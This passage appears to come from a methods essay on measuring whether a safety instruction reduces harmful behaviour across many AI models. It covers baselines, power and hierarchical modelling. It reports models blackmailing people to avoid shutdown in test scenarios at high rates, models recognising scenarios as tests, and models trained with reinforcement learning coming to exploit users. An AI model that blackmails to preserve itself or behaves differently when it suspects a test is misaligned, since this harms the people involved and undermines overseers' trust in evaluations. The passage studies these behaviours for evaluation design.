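| Pilot, no instruction | 150 | Choose 100 scenarios from 150 candidates |
| First baseline | 200 | Rank the models by starting harm rate |
| Second baseline | 200 | Measure noise and the effect of neutral text |
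| Neutral instruction | 200 | Starting point for calculating the gain |
| Safety instruction | 200 | End point for calculating the gain |

That is 950 runs per model and 28,500 for 30 models. The 22-model study cost about $440 for roughly 7,000 judged responses, or 6.3 cents each. At that price, 28,500 runs would cost about $1,800, although newer models or longer scenarios could raise the cost.

The neutral instruction should match the safety instruction in length and position but concern something irrelevant, such as how to format an email. Any added text might change a model's behavior. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 that a compliance team would review its actions, blackmail fell from 91% to 71%. They note that the model may have treated this as an implicit safety instruction, so it wasn't neutral, but the result shows that a sentence with no explicit rule can have a large effect. The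 gain from the safety instruction would be the harm rate with neutral text minus the harm rate with safety text. Comparing the neutral condition with the second baseline would show the effect of the extra text alone.

As in Chiolero and colleagues' design with two baseline readings, the first baseline goes on the horizontal axis and isn't used to calculate the gain, so the expected slope is zero if every model gains equally. If the same baseline were used for both, the expected slope would be 1 - R, which is positive because a starting harm rate that is too high by chance also makes the fall look larger. The two baselines also give an estimate of R. With 200 runs, each baseline has an error of about 2.9 points, based on Miller's decoding variance. If the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 25 points, R is about 0.99, and noise would barely flatten the slope.

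The pilot sorts the scenarios by difficulty. With one run from each of the 30 models, a scenario's average harm rate has a standard error of at most 9 percentage points, which is precise enough to separate mild scenarios from severe ones. The researchers should then discard the pilot results, because chance affected which scenarios were chosen, and reusing the same results would bias the baseline.

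Graded difficulty is the cheapest way to deal with floors and ceilings. The number of runs needed for a given standard error s in log-odds is

n = 1/(s² × p(1 - p)).

To get a standard error of 0.2, a model with a harm rate of 50% needs 100 runs and a model at 99% needs about 2,500. Changing the scenario is easier than running it 25 times as often. DeepSeek Chat blackmailed in 72% of runs of the full scenario, but in 24% when it faced a shutdown without a conflict over the company's goals. A similar change might bring Gemini and V4 Pro down from 99% to a range where their gains are easier to measure.

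More pressure could do the same for some of the safest models, but others may stay at zero in every scenario. Measuring an effect on them directly would require many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a study would need

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995)/0.005² ≈ 4,700

runs in each condition. For models that stay at the floor, it would be more honest to report an upper limit on the harm rate and leave the gain blank. The rule for leaving a model out should use the pilot, because excluding models after seeing their gains would bias the slope.

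Grading the scenarios doesn't stop models from recognizing them as tests. Researchers could write half of the scenarios at each level to look like ordinary deployments and check whether the gain is smaller in those. This would work only if the models recognize those scenarios as tests less often.

### What a hierarchical model adds

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, propose hierarchical statistical models for this kind of data, with repeated runs inside scenarios, scenarios inside domains, and several AI models taking the same tests. These statistical models work with counts and log-odds, like the clinical-trial model, and can include terms for the scenario and the developer. The software, the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* package, reads logs from Inspect, the testing framework the 22-model study used.

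The main benefit is partial pooling, in which the estimate for each model or scenario also uses data from the others. Luettgau and colleagues say this keeps estimates stable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. How much it helps depends on how similar the models are. Among the six models with high baselines, the true gains in log-odds have a standard deviation of about 1.8. A simple version of partial pooling would leave Gemini's gain at 2.9 and reduce its standard error only from 1.04 to about 0.9.

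Partial pooling can mislead readers about models at the floor. Claude Opus 4.7's results contain almost no information about the instruction's effect, so a hierarchical model would give it roughly the average gain of the others, about 3 in log-odds, with an interval from about -0.6 to 6.7. A reader who saw only the estimate might think the instruction had worked on Claude. A report should therefore show which estimates come mainly from a model's own data.

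Luettgau and colleagues also suggest inferring a difference when two intervals don't overlap. This rule is conservative, so it misses some differences. The intervals for V4 Pro's gain (2.0 to 6.0) and V3.2's gain (0.8 to 2.7) overlap, yet the interval for the difference between the gains just excludes zero. Calculating the interval for the difference directly is better, and a hierarchical model makes this easy.

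The study should report both the slope in log-odds and the number of harmful runs prevented per 1,000 at each level of difficulty. The claim that the instruction works better on less safe models is much stronger if those models gain more on both scales. If they gain more on one scale and less on the other, the results would not support a general claim that the instruction works better on less safe models or on safer ones.

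### Why more runs can't replace more models

Extra runs make each model's gain more precise, but the slope also depends on how much models differ for reasons unrelated to their baselines. If M models have baselines with standard deviation D, their gains vary around the line with standard deviation τ, and each gain has a standard error of s, then approximately

standard error of the slope = √(τ² + s²)/(D × √(M - 1)).

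τ can be roughly estimated from nine models in the blackmail tests: the six in the first table, plus Gemma, Ministral and Llama 3.1 70B (whose rate fell from 3% to 1%). With sampling noise subtracted, their gains in log-odds vary around the fitted line by about 1.35, which is the estimate of τ. Suppose the new study has an s of 0.3 and its baselines have a standard deviation of 1.5, which puts most of them between 5% and 95%. The smallest slope the study could detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors.

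| Models | Standard error of the slope | Smallest detectable slope |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.46 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| 30 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.26 |

A slope of 0.48 means a model whose baseline is 1 higher in log-odds gains 0.48 more. With 30 models and unlimited runs, the smallest detectable slope would still be 0.47. Nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between models.

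The nine existing models have a slope of 0.43, with an interval of -0.02 to 0.89. When gains are measured in percentage points, the correlation between baseline and gain is 0.53, with an interval of -0.20 to 0.88. Both estimates suggest larger gains in less safe models, but both intervals include zero. The researchers also singled out some of the nine as unusually responsive or resistant, so the nine aren't a fair sample of the 22.

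With so few models, a single model can change the sign of a correlation. Among the six models with high baselines, the correlation between baseline and gain in points is 0.37, but it is -0.64 without DeepSeek Chat. DeepSeek Chat has the lowest baseline and the smallest gain of the six, and the other five baselines lie within 8 points of each other.

*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026), a study of medical advice, has the same limit. It compares how much important information a model leaves out when answering a patient and a doctor about the same case. Gringras predicted in advance that models with more safety training would show a larger gap. Across five models, the rank correlation was 0.10, with a 90% interval of -0.79 to 0.85.

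Gringras notes that the correlation would have had to exceed 0.90 to be significant. Only five of the 120 possible orders of five models have a rank correlation of 0.90 or more with the predicted order, so the models would have had to follow the prediction almost perfectly. A further test could not show that the correlation was close to zero either, so the result is no evidence against the prediction. Removing Claude Opus 4.6 alone from the printed results changes the correlation from 0.10 to -0.80.

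Even with 11 models, a correlation can depend on a single one. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 small models in settings where harmful behavior could earn rewards, and tested whether existing safety benchmarks predicted which models would learn to exploit users. On a set of political questions, models that scored as less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with a user's opinion) tended to learn less harmful behavior, with a correlation of -0.57. Eshuijs and colleagues report that removing a single model can eliminate or reverse this correlation.

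It is unclear how much the correlation changes when one model is removed. The reported values range from -0.03 to 0.44, but they should normally lie around the full result of -0.57, so one of the figures may be wrong. The bootstrap interval of -0.76 to -0.36 makes the correlation look more certain than it is, because it comes from resampling training runs while keeping the same 11 models. An ordinary confidence interval for a correlation of -0.57 among 11 models runs from about -0.87 to 0.05.

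The same study shows why the scenarios must also vary. Larger models learned less of the harmful behavior when the system prompt described a therapy chatbot (a correlation of -0.84 with size), but more of it when the prompt described a general assistant giving advice (0.81). Researchers who tested only one setting would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

Thirty models may also provide less information than thirty unrelated models would. Models from one developer often share training data and methods, and four of the six in the first table come from DeepSeek. If the gains of three models from the same developer correlate at 0.5, those models provide about as much information about the average gain as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5 unrelated models. Adding models from new developers is therefore better than adding more versions from the same one.

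A researcher who can test only six models can still report each gain with its interval and compare particular pairs. The difference between V4 Flash and V3.2 is clear from 400 runs, and it doesn't depend on a slope across models.
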